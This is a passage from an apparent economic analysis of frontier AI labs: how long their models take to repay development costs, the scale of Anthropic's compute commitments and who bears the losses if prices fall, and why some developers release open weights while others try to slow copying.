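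Revenue growth at the two companies was similar, but their costs were very different. OpenAI's adjusted costs were about $20.9 billion, and its revenue covered a little less than half of them. Anthropic had higher revenue and lower costs. The difference is probably partly due to the many people who use ChatGPT without paying. OpenAI has begun to earn money from these users through advertising, which Sevilla and colleagues thought could add between $2 billion and $15 billion a year. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the advertising business was on track for $1 billion a year by August.

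Investors also have reason to treat OpenAI's own figures with some care. Landymore notes that in October the company put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

OpenAI's losses do not disprove Amodei's argument, because the company in his example also loses more than it earns every year. The third-quarter loss would look the same whether GPT-6 Astra was repaying its cost several times over or not at all. The improvement from $1.50 to $1.09 is encouraging but also inconclusive, since it could come from more profitable models or from research spending that grew more slowly than sales.

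### The return on a single model

Anthropic's figures allow a rough version of Epoch's calculation. The company spent $9.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026. If its gross margin had stayed at about 85% in the third quarter, its gross profit for the quarter would have been $14.4 billion, or $4.8 billion a month. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the company's current revenue comes from models six months old or less. Eighty percent of the gross profit is $3.8 billion a month, which would cover the half-year's research and development spending in two and a half months.

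The margin probably fell in the third quarter because of the expensive short-term computing. At a 65% margin, repayment would take a little over three months. It would take about six if marketing, administration and other costs were also subtracted at their first-half rate of about 30% of revenue. GPT-5 would never have earned back its research costs on that stricter basis, because those other costs used up nearly all its gross profit.

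So Anthropic seems to need a lead of roughly three to six months, which is within the range of current estimates of how far open-weight models trail. The contrast with GPT-5 is mainly due to gross margin. Sevilla and colleagues note that in December 2025 Anthropic itself was projecting a margin of only about 40%, at which it would need more than five months even before counting other costs. Some of the change may reflect how the accounts divide computing between customers and research, because a lab that counts more of it as research reports a higher gross margin. But Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on all computing also roughly tripled between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, and that measure doesn't depend on how the spending is categorised.

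This calculation still covers the whole company rather than a single model. Some of the $9.7 billion paid for models that Anthropic had not released by September, and some of the work behind its summer models took place in 2025. The accounts divide spending by type and quarter, and revenue mainly between usage fees and subscriptions. To calculate the return on Claude Fable 5, an investor would need its monthly sales, the computing it used and its share of research that served several models. Even Anthropic's staff would have to choose that share somewhat arbitrarily.

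It is also unclear how much of the money was a return on being ahead, because Anthropic may have earned much of its gross profit after rivals had matched it. Its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, despite the period of poorer model quality that Mowshowitz describes. Rijo reports that its net revenue retention was about 900%, which normally means that customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. Some of that spending would have gone to the newest Claude model, whether or not it was the best on the market.

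Azhar's figure of 80% has a similar problem. When a customer upgrades from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the newer model gets the credit for revenue that the older one was already earning. Suppose a lab earns $4 billion a month, releases a new model and then earns $5 billion, with $4 billion of it from the new model. If customers would otherwise have stayed with the old model, the release added only $1 billion a month. If half of them would have left for a rival, it added $3 billion. The return on the model depends on which of these is true, and a company's accounts can't show that because they record only actual sales.

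## How do short leads and free weights change what is invested, and who bears the loss?

When rivals quickly copy the model a lab already sells, the lab can have more reason to invest in a better one, but it has less reason if it expects them to copy the new one just as quickly. Spending has so far risen steeply, much of it through long-term computing contracts. If model prices fall faster than use grows, the labs' shareholders will take the first losses, but cloud companies, chip makers and lenders now carry a good deal of the risk.

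### Profit with the next model and without it

A lab's incentive to build a new model is the difference between the lab's profit with it and without it. A new model can therefore earn back its cost and still be a poor investment, because the old model might have earned nearly as much.

Two hypothetical labs would each make $10 billion next year, before development costs, if they released a new model that costs $5 billion to develop. The first has loyal customers and would still make $8 billion by selling its old model. The second would make only $1 billion from its old model, because customers can replace it with free weights. The new model adds $2 billion for the first lab, less than it costs to develop, so that lab should wait. It adds $9 billion for the second lab, which should go ahead. After development costs, the second lab has $5 billion left and the first has $8 billion, so free weights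 have made the second lab invest more and earn less.

Copying can also stop the investment. If the exposed lab expects rivals to match its new model within weeks, it may expect to make only $4 billion with the model, $3 billion more than without it. In that case, the lab shouldn't spend $5 billion to get the model.

Frontier labs look more like the exposed lab. Zhang and colleagues found that the typical frontier version on OpenRouter soon lost most of its share of revenue, and only the growth in total spending kept its sales up. A lab that had kept its share for a year would have earned about twelve times as much. In a market growing that fast, a lab that stops improving its models mostly loses the additional sales it would have gained as the market grew.

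Heavy investment is therefore weak evidence that labs expect high profits. Suppose two equal labs each make $6 billion if neither releases a new model. If only one does, it makes $12 billion before development costs and the other makes nothing. If both do, each makes $6 billion before those costs. If development costs $5 billion, a lab does better by building whatever its rival does. It ends up with $7 billion instead of $6 billion if the rival waits, and $1 billion instead of nothing if the rival builds. So both build, and each ends up with $1 billion when it could have had $6 billion. The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that better models only move customers between labs. In coding, they have clearly created new business as well.

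### Monopolists, challengers and close rivals

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow compared what a monopolist and a firm in a competitive industry would gain from a cost-saving invention if the inventor could stop others from copying it. A monopolist that makes $6 billion now and would make $10 billion with the invention gains $4 billion. A newcomer who took over the market with it would gain the whole $10 billion. Economists call this difference the replacement effect, because part of the monopolist's new profit only replaces the old.

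The effect depends on the monopolist's existing profit being safe, an assumption that fits frontier labs poorly. It may fit Google's search business better, since a chatbot's answer can replace a results page that carries adverts. Even there, Google has to consider that a competitor's chatbot could do the same.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery based their argument in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) on that kind of threat. Say a monopolist makes $10 billion, and a newcomer is close to patenting a rival technology. If the newcomer succeeds, competition will leave the monopolist with $4 billion and give the newcomer $3 billion. The patent is worth $3 billion to the newcomer but $6 billion to the monopolist, who will outbid the newcomer for it and might never use it. Their argument holds only if one patent is enough to keep the newcomer out and the highest spender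 is sure to get it. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that when success is uncertain and the invention is important enough, the newcomer invests more than the monopolist.

Neither of Gilbert and Newbery's conditions holds for AI models, because several labs have reached similar capability separately and no patent stopped them. Their argument may fit computing better. When one lab reserves a data centre for ten years, its rivals can't use it. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic's prospectus describes the market for computing as "intensely competitive". Labs may therefore value some of the capacity they buy more highly because their rivals can't have it. It is hard to know how much more, since a lab that only feared a shortage would also sign early.

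Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found evidence that competition can either encourage or discourage innovation. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), they compared profit margins with patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, among British listed companies between 1973 and 1994. Innovation was highest in industries with moderate competition, a pattern known as an inverted U. In their explanation, tougher competition makes two level firms try harder to get ahead, because staying level becomes less profitable. But it may lead a firm that is well behind to give up, because it would earn less by catching up.

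Aamir Hashmi looked for the curve in American data in 2013 and found a mildly negative relation instead, so it is not a general law. But the explanation for the curve is still useful for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are nearly level, so price competition and free weights should push them to invest. A company a year behind has much less reason to invest, because it would have to spend billions to match models that Chinese developers give away.

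The theory assumes that a leader can never get more than one step ahead, because the laggard copies the previous step at no cost. This is close to how the AI industry works. In the theory, a leader that is one step ahead stops investing, since another step would not widen the gap. Leading AI labs keep investing. They have several close rivals, any of which may catch up or overtake them within weeks.

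John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explains why a bigger market may not have room for more labs. If a market yields $10 billion of gross profit a year and taking part costs $1 billion a year, ten firms can break even. If the market grows tenfold and the cost of taking part stays the same, a hundred can. But if firms can win customers by spending more on quality, they will use the larger profits to outspend each other. If that raises the cost of taking part to $25 billion a year, only four can break even. Sutton compared twenty food and drink industries across six countries and found that in those with heavy advertising, the largest firms kept a substantial share even in big markets.

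Sutton's argument fits the frontier labs because training is a fixed cost that raises quality, and some customers pay well for quality. It fits less well where better models also cost more to run, because a lab then can't win every customer by spending more on development. The argument also assumes that each firm pays for its own quality. If followers can copy most of that quality for a tenth of the cost, the likely result is a few labs at the frontier and many just behind them, which is roughly how the industry looks.

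### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's prospectus is the best evidence of how much one lab has staked on staying ahead, but published totals of the lab's commitments range from $475 billion to more than $900 billion. The filing of 26 October left the overall figure blank, as Rijo points out, so reporters added up different sets of contracts. Anthropic gave its own total a week later and raised it slightly on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

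| Who reported it | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn | at least $475 billion | Cloud computing |
| Forlini | $542 to 567 billion | $417 billion of contracts, plus further capacity from 2028 |
| Tully | $630 billion | Seven service contracts and equipment leases |
| Kahn | up to $750 billion | Cloud computing and chip leases |
| Mowshowitz | roughly $800 billion | Computing, without a breakdown |
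| Rijo | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's total on 2 November |
| EconoTimes | $900.9 billion | Anthropic's total on 10 November |

Most of the jump from roughly $800 billion to $895.4 billion therefore probably comes from counting more of Anthropic's existing contracts, not from new ones signed within a week, although the commitment to Google did rise by about $7 billion. Even the company's own total may be low. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, notes that the table of obligations leaves out another $125 to 150 billion of Google computing for 2028 to 2031. Adding it would bring the total above $1 trillion.

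Tully found that 70% of the $630 billion, or $441 billion, was non-cancellable. That percentage may not apply to the $900.9 billion, because the additional contracts may have different terms. Anthropic has guaranteed the three largest cloud companies alone at least $276.2 billion: $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Sean explains that if Anthropic uses less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can cancel blocks of Microsoft capacity only if Microsoft fails to deliver them or otherwise breaks the contract.

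Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is much easier to end. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October the two had expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion. By Tully's count, Anthropic could cancel $189 billion, and SpaceX accounts for nearly two thirds of that if the later deals have the same notice period. The notice period is also a risk for Anthropic, since SpaceX develops its own AI models and could take the chips back.

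The payments grow quickly. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year after 30 September 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. After the first year, the payments therefore average about $117 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year. To keep earning $1.72 in revenue for each dollar spent on computing, as it did that quarter, it would need about $200 billion a year, roughly three times as much.

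At the end of June, according to Kahn, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come from customers, just over 1% of what it has promised its suppliers. Many customers can cut their use or leave at short notice, and the company has been offering discounts to those who commit to a minimum for several years. A five-year equipment lease lasts as long as fifteen four-month leads in a row, so Anthropic will have to pay for today's chips with revenue from models it hasn't built yet.

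Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic had to order capacity years before it knew what revenue the capacity would bring. Ordering too little would send customers to rivals, and ordering too much could leave it unable to pay. He said the company planned around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expected to beat nine times out of ten. That policy is cautious if the forecasts are good, but nobody has much experience of forecasting a business that grew fourteenfold in a year. Most of the commitments also date from after he spoke.

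### The cloud companies' own commitments

The companies that rent computing to the labs have made larger spending commitments. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of them at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at the end of October, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). About $1.3 trillion is for leases and $1.9 trillion for equipment, energy and other purchases. Alphabet's share was over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta's was over $800 billion, almost half of it for data-centre leases that haven't started and run for up to 30 years.

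Not all of this is for AI. Meta's total includes consumer devices, and Alphabet's and Amazon's include content licences. The count also leaves out existing leases and debt. In August Morgan Stanley estimated that seven companies, including Nvidia, had about $3 trillion in commitments off their balance sheets and another $770 billion or so in debt and leases on them, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). These totals can't be added to Anthropic's, because the same data centre may be counted once as Anthropic's commitment to Google and again as Google's commitment to a landlord or chip supplier.

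This year's spending is already straining some of the world's most profitable companies. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) put the large technology companies' expected capital spending for 2026 at $745 billion. Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell 91% in a year, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*. By October, Meta and Alphabet were spending more cash than they took in.

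Oracle's free cash flow had already turned negative, according to IT之家. The company expects it to be positive again by 2028, and plans to put less of its own money into each project at the start by using supplier finance and advance payments from customers. Suppliers and customers would then have more to lose if a project failed.

### Who loses if prices fall faster than use grows

The first losses depend on why the price of tokens falls. The table starts with a lab that takes in $100 and spends $15 of it serving customers, in line with Anthropic's gross margin in the first half of 2026. In every other row, the price per token has fallen 60%.

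| What happens | Lab's revenue | Computing used | Lab's gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 | 100 | $85 |
| Rivals undercut the lab; use doubles | $80 | 200 | $50 |
| Models need 60% less computing; use doubles | $80 | 80 | $68 |
| Models need 60% less computing; use quadruples | $160 | 160 | $136 |

When rivals force the price down, the lab's gross profit falls by two fifths while data centres do twice as much business. If better software lowers the price instead and use only doubles, the lab and the data centres both lose. Minimum payments shift more of that loss to the lab, because it still owes rent on chips it no longer needs.

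Anthropic's shareholders could absorb substantial losses. Mowshowitz observes that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, almost enough to cover the next two years' payments at the first year's rate without any revenue. At the higher rate that follows, that money would last just over a year. OpenAI, which still makes heavy losses, depends much more on raising new money.

If a lab can't pay, its cloud suppliers lose next. OpenAI and Anthropic account for over $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion of orders on the big cloud companies' books, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. Even a non-cancellable contract doesn't protect a supplier if the customer runs out of money. Some suppliers are also shareholders. Amazon, for example, would lose on both its contract and its stake if Anthropic failed. Anthropic's minimum payments make up about 19% of the orders at Amazon's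 cloud business, by Sean's calculation, and Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $60.6 billion in February 2026.

Grogan goes further and argues that these arrangements created the labs' high valuations. A cloud company invests in a lab, the lab spends the money on that company's computing, and the higher spending justifies a higher valuation at the next round. An ordinary investor would press the lab to economise, but an investor that sells it computing has little reason to. Grogan is right about the incentives, but the sums are too small to fully explain the valuations. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option for up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic agreed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's computing, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Even if Amazon invests the full amount, Anthropic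 must find three quarters of the money elsewhere, and in 2026 much of what it spent came from customers.

Chip makers normally get paid when they deliver, so they would mainly lose future orders if a lab failed. Some have taken on more risk by guaranteeing their customers' debts. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such deal, for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. Senior lenders, who are repaid first, provide $30 billion, and junior lenders provide $4.5 billion. Broadcom, which benefits when more of these systems go into service, has agreed to cover most of any shortfall for the senior lenders, up to a reported $29 billion.

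If a default happened with the whole loan outstanding and the chips then sold for $32 billion, the senior lenders would get everything back and the junior lenders would lose $2.5 billion. If the chips sold for $15 billion, the junior lenders would lose all their money and Broadcom would pay the senior lenders the remaining $15 billion they were owed. The senior lenders would lose money only if the chips were almost worthless. In practice, the loan grows in about 16 stages as the chips arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays, so the sums at risk would usually be smaller. Broadcom could also take over the lease.

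The junior lenders receive 8.5% interest, and most of the senior lenders receive 5.75%. On the $24 billion lent at the lower rate, the difference is $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats this as the most that Broadcom's guarantee could be worth, because the senior lenders also benefit from being repaid first.

The buildings have separate loans. Lenders have put $15.2 billion into five data centres that the company Fluidstack will rent and make available to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, the debt pays 7.75% even with Google's support, so lenders evidently see considerable risk.

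Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to limit AI computing in the near term. The evidence supports that, since investors lent nearly $50 billion for a project that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. But this shows only that investors were willing to lend. The guarantees from Google and Broadcom are least dependable in a general slump, when both companies would be losing orders and might have to pay out on several deals at once.

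### Could data centres pay even if models do not?

Cheap models may be bad for labs but good for owners of computing capacity, as in the table's row where rivals undercut the lab. Mills reports that Citadel Securities found total spending on AI rising as the price per token fell, and that Morgan Stanley expected competition from Chinese developers to increase demand for computing because more customers could afford AI. A model with free weights still needs chips to run on, so a data centre that loses a lab as its tenant could rent to a company that hosts open-weight models.

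The recent shortage of computing capacity supports this. Anthropic paid well above its usual rates for short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, so owners of spare chips could evidently rent them out. But the rise in spending is weak evidence that lower prices increase spending, because models also became more capable over the same months. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of how buyers react to price suggested that cheaper tokens do not raise total spending in the short run.

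Growing use doesn't guarantee that the original investors get their money back. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than they could sell. Internet traffic kept growing, as they had predicted, but WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, and other companies later used the fibre cheaply. A data centre's owner similarly needs customers soon enough, and at a high enough rent, to repay the loan. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, according to Tully, and newer chips can make them uncompetitive within a few years. Power connections and buildings keep their value much longer.

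If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders' loss in the Broadcom deal will therefore depend on the reason. If customers have moved to cheaper models, someone else may want the chips, and the loss could be small. If demand for AI has turned out lower than expected, the chips will come up for sale when few people want them. Data centres are harder to copy than models, but they still lose value when too many have been built.

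### Who would pay for frontier training if imitators took most of the return?

Cloud and chip companies might pay for models that earn nothing themselves. If a $10 billion model led customers to buy $40 billion more computing, at a 30% profit to the sellers, the sellers would gain $12 billion between them. But each would prefer the others to pay for the model. A company with a quarter of the sales would gain only $3 billion, and it would need more than five sixths of them to justify paying for the model alone. The suppliers could share the cost, or one could pay for a cheaper model that was good enough to increase demand.

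Chip makers and cloud companies already finance the labs. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, including $15 billion that large cloud companies had promised earlier. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, listed the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix among the investors. These investors received shares in a company with fast-growing revenue, so their investment is weak evidence of whether they would pay for models whose returns went to imitators.

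The same round included MGX of Abu Dhabi and Singapore's Temasek, which are state-owned or state-backed but invest for profit. A government might instead accept a loss for the sake of security. Grogan argues that a government that holds a model's weights doesn't depend on a company that might withdraw its service or run out of money, and expects governments to develop secret models. Most would struggle with the scale of spending. The American federal government spends roughly $200 billion a year on research and development of every kind, and Anthropic's commitments alone average $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030, although much of that computing will serve customers. A government that paid for a secret model would also have no reason to let businesses use it.

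If nobody replaced the labs' spending, frontier development would probably shrink rather than stop. In the earlier example, it was not worth spending $5 billion on a model that added $3 billion, but it might still have been worth spending $2 billion on a smaller one. If one lab gave up, its customers would go to the other labs, making the next model more profitable for those labs.

The growth rates that Gundlach and colleagues estimated suggest roughly how much progress would slow if leading labs stopped raising their budgets. The labs' effective computing would grow 3.9-fold a year instead of 14-fold, so an increase that now takes one year would take almost two. It could take longer still, because labs find better algorithms partly by running expensive experiments, and imitators would have fewer new ideas to copy.

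## Why do some developers release their weights while others try to slow the copying?

Developers that give models away usually earn their money from something else, such as cloud computing or advertising, or have few paying customers to lose. Labs that depend on selling access to the best models have a commercial interest in slowing copying, and have tried to do so through contracts, restricted access and appeals to government. They also warn that criminals can misuse weights that anyone can download. Their commercial interest and their concern about misuse mostly support the same policies, so outsiders can't easily tell which matters more to them.

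### Why give a model away?

Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people want more of the other. A model needs chips to run on, so a company that sells chips or rents out computing power gains when models are cheap.

Suppose businesses have 1,000 jobs that AI could do, with values spread evenly from nothing to $10. Each job needs computing that sells for $2, half of which is profit. If the model's developer charges a further $6 per job, businesses will use AI only for the 200 jobs worth more than $8, and the seller of computing makes a $200 profit. If the model is free, they will use it for 800 jobs and the seller makes $800. Customers spend $1,600 in both cases, but when the model is free, all of it goes on computing. A seller without competitors could then raise its price to $5.50, sell enough computing for 450 jobs and make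 $2,025, so customers may not keep what they save on the model.

The Chinese-language commentary *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (心怡, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as saying that free AI is good for hardware, chips and data centres. But Nvidia also gains when the labs profit, because they spend the money on computing. If free models ruined the labs, Nvidia would sell more chips for running models and probably fewer for training them.

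Alibaba has a simpler reason to release weights, which is to attract customers to its cloud. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and charges businesses to run them there. By August 2026, other developers had published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Qwen on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Rival clouds can host Qwen too, so Alibaba gets only part of the business that its models create.

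Cheap models can also hurt competitors that have nothing else to sell. In May 2024 DeepSeek cut its prices to about a hundredth of GPT-4 Turbo's. Alibaba responded with cuts of up to 97%, and Baidu made its main models free. As 心怡 explains, the large companies could recover their losses by renting out computing power, but some start-ups spent more on running a model than the large companies charged for theirs. In January 2025 one of the start-ups, 01.AI, gave up training very large models, and its team joined Alibaba's cloud business.

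DeepSeek and Moonshot have no large cloud business to support, but free weights help a late entrant find users. A company that would never send its data to an unknown Chinese supplier may still run that supplier's model on its own servers. A late entrant also has little revenue to lose. Moonshot's annual revenue was about $300 million in mid-2026.

Anthropic took in that much in less than two days that summer, so Moonshot risked far less revenue by publishing its weights than Anthropic would have. A developer that releases its weights can also still charge for its own service. Moonshot priced Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the same as Anthropic's long-standing price for Sonnet. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each, so most customers will pay someone to run it for them.

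Developers may have motives besides profit for releasing their weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described open source as more of a cultural act than a commercial one, and a reputation for openness may help a company recruit researchers.

### Meta's changes of course

Meta published the weights of its Llama models until 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that releasing any one model "isn't giving away a massive advantage" over the next best, according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* This is a good argument for a developer that is slightly behind, because customers would pay little extra for its model anyway, but a poor one for a leader.

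In 2026 Meta began to treat its models differently depending on how good they were:

| Date | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed, with a private preview for selected partners |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed, at $1.25 and $4.25 per million tokens |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open weights, small enough for a laptop |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Closed, at $4 and $20 per million tokens |
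| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open weights, 816 billion parameters |

When Meta closed Muse Spark in April, it said it hoped to open later versions, according to Fortune (2026). Meta first charged businesses for a model with its July release, and Quartz reports that Zuckerberg put the price at roughly a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for comparable models. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can subsidise its models with advertising revenue, which labs that depend on subscriptions and usage fees can't do. Fortune reported that Meta promised in August to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2.

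Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents Wonder and a larger version as the company's most capable models, which Meta offers only through its own services. The price listed in *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026) matches Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5.5, so Meta stopped undercutting its rivals so steeply once it had a better model to sell. Three days later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced weights that can run on two desktop computers. Muse Spark Open appears to be the promised version 1.2, and Meta was by then selling version 1.3. The licence for Muse Spark Open lets "many developers" use it for free, which implies that some must pay.

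Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI lab, cited security and performance when he discussed the releases (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Meta also has a commercial reason to keep its best model closed and release the next-best one. In an August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that rivals copy innovations within months but that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable" (PPC Land).

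Patience says that Meta has no cloud business or corporate sales force and makes no money directly from either October model. The second point is an exaggeration, since Meta charges for Wonder, but the sums are probably small next to its $59 billion of advertising revenue in a quarter. Meta's gain from the open model is less obvious than Alibaba's gain from Qwen. Cheaper AI may help small businesses make more adverts, and it puts pressure on OpenAI, which now sells advertising too.

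Meta also seems to trade cheap access for data. It lists a "Contributor" version of Muse Spark 1.3 at 10 and 20 cents per million tokens, over 90% below the standard price. The investor Tunguz says Meta subsidises access in return for records of how people use the model, which it would otherwise have to buy from specialist suppliers.

### A model of how open to be

In a paper revised in November 2026, Xu and colleagues analyse a developer whose openness helps its customers now but also helps its rivals later. This incumbent sells access to its model to a deployer, such as the maker of a coding assistant, which adapts the model and serves the users. In the second of two periods, an entrant offers the deployer a competing model.

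The incumbent moves first. It chooses a high or a low fee, w, and a level of openness, η₁, which covers access to weights, documentation, tools and the right to adapt the model. The deployer then decides how good to make its application. Openness makes the work cheaper:

cost of adaptation = cQ₁² / (1 + η₁)

Q₁ is the quality of the application. It is also the amount of use, because in this model people use an application in proportion to its quality. The constant c sets how expensive adaptation is. If the deployer earns θ per unit of use and pays the fee w, its most profitable choice is

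Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − w) / 2c

So a lower fee or greater openness leads to a better application and more use.

By the second period, the deployer has learned how the incumbent's model fails and how to get good results from it. This divides the cost of adapting the incumbent's next model by 1 + kQ₁, where k is the strength of the learning. But the incumbent's published tools and documentation also make the entrant's model easier to adopt, and they divide that cost by 1 + η₁. Both developers charge the low fee and choose full openness in the second period, so the deployer stays with the incumbent only if

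kQ₁ ≥ η₁

In other words, what the deployer has learned about the incumbent's model must be worth at least as much as the help that openness gives the entrant. The incumbent has three strategies worth considering:

- **Harvest:** charge the high fee with full openness, earn as much as possible now, and lose the deployer later.
- **Defend:** charge the high fee but restrict openness just enough to keep the deployer.
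- **Dominate:** charge the low fee, so that the deployer uses the model more and learns more about it. The incumbent can then be fairly open and still keep the deployer.

The paper illustrates these with θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5. Its equations then give:

| Learning, k | Best strategy | Fee | Openness | First-period use | Incumbent's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
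| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 7.9 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

When learning is weak, the incumbent could keep the deployer at the high fee only by cutting openness to 0.14. It would lose more in the first period than it would gain in the second, so it stays fully open. Once k passes about 0.19, keeping the deployer becomes worthwhile and openness drops sharply. Openness then rises gradually, because stronger learning lets the incumbent reveal more without losing the deployer. Above about 0.24, the incumbent does better with the low fee, and openness jumps up.

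### When compulsory openness backfires

If a government requires full openness, nothing changes for an incumbent that would choose Harvest, because it is already fully open. An incumbent that would choose Defend has to open up but keeps the same fee, and total welfare (the three firms' profits plus the benefit to users) rises.

An incumbent that would choose Dominate can no longer keep the deployer, so it has no reason to offer a low first-period fee, which it raises from 0.5 to 2.5. With k at 0.26, first-period use falls from 5.4 to 3.1, while second-period use rises from 13.6 to 14.1 because the entrant's model is easier to adapt. Welfare falls by 13.0 in the first period and rises by 8.4 in the second, a net loss of about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

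With these numbers, the requirement lowers welfare only in a narrow range, when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267. Below that range it does no harm overall, and above it the incumbent could keep the deployer even with full openness.

The result also depends on learning that doesn't transfer between models. If much of the deployer's experience carries over to the entrant's model, the trap can disappear. The modest effects of moving prompts between models, described earlier, suggest that a good deal of experience transfers. The trap can also disappear if openness helps the entrant less than it helps the incumbent's own customers. And if entering the market is costly, compulsory openness may bring in a competitor that would otherwise stay out, which can raise welfare.

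Other assumptions match the AI industry less closely. The analysis assumes that the two models are equally capable, that neither developer invests in a better one, and that the deployer ignores the future when it decides how much to adapt. It also assumes that the incumbent controls the price of using its model however open it is. But once a developer publishes its weights, other hosts can undercut it, so it would struggle to combine full openness with a high fee. The analysis therefore fits documentation and tools better than free weights. It also leaves out income from chips, cloud services and advertising, which is the main reason Nvidia and Meta support open models.

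### Contracts, restricted access and chips

Closed labs forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs, but these terms are hard to enforce. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, ten million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $800,000. A rival that spread the requests over 1,000 accounts would spend $800 on each, much as an ordinary small business might. According to TNW (2026), Amodei has acknowledged that labs can often identify such accounts only after a lot of distillation has happened.

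Labs can also slow copying by revealing less. OpenAI showed users of o1 a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, partly for competitive reasons. Hiding the full text makes distillation less useful, but it also makes answers harder for honest customers to check.

Even when a lab suspects a particular rival, copying is hard to prove. Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot of using Claude's outputs to train Kimi K3. Moonshot had denied doing so the day before and credited its own architecture, as 心怡 reports. A lab can sue a customer for breaking its terms, but a foreign court may not help, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

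A lab can restrict who uses its model. According to TNW, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations early use of its cyber models so they can find and fix security flaws. Fewer users mean fewer opportunities for distillation and misuse, but also less revenue.

Export controls limit a rival's computing power. At the growth rates discussed earlier, halving that power would set the rival back by a little over three months. Anthropic supports strict controls on chips for China and argues that distillation partly defeats them, because it lets a developer build a better model than its chips would otherwise allow. Zuckerberg also supports controls on chips, but defends distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Each position suits the company that holds it, since Meta can buy chips that its Chinese competitors can't and has less to lose from distillation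 than Anthropic does.

### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 turned these differences into a public argument. Around 20 July, reports appeared that the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government would review whether Chinese companies were stealing American intellectual property and that it could impose sanctions, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang leads charge for open source AI*.

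On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both labs were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, but not that either had asked for a ban. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national system to test models. 心怡's later account goes further than Axios' report, in that it has the labs asking the government to hold off their competitors.

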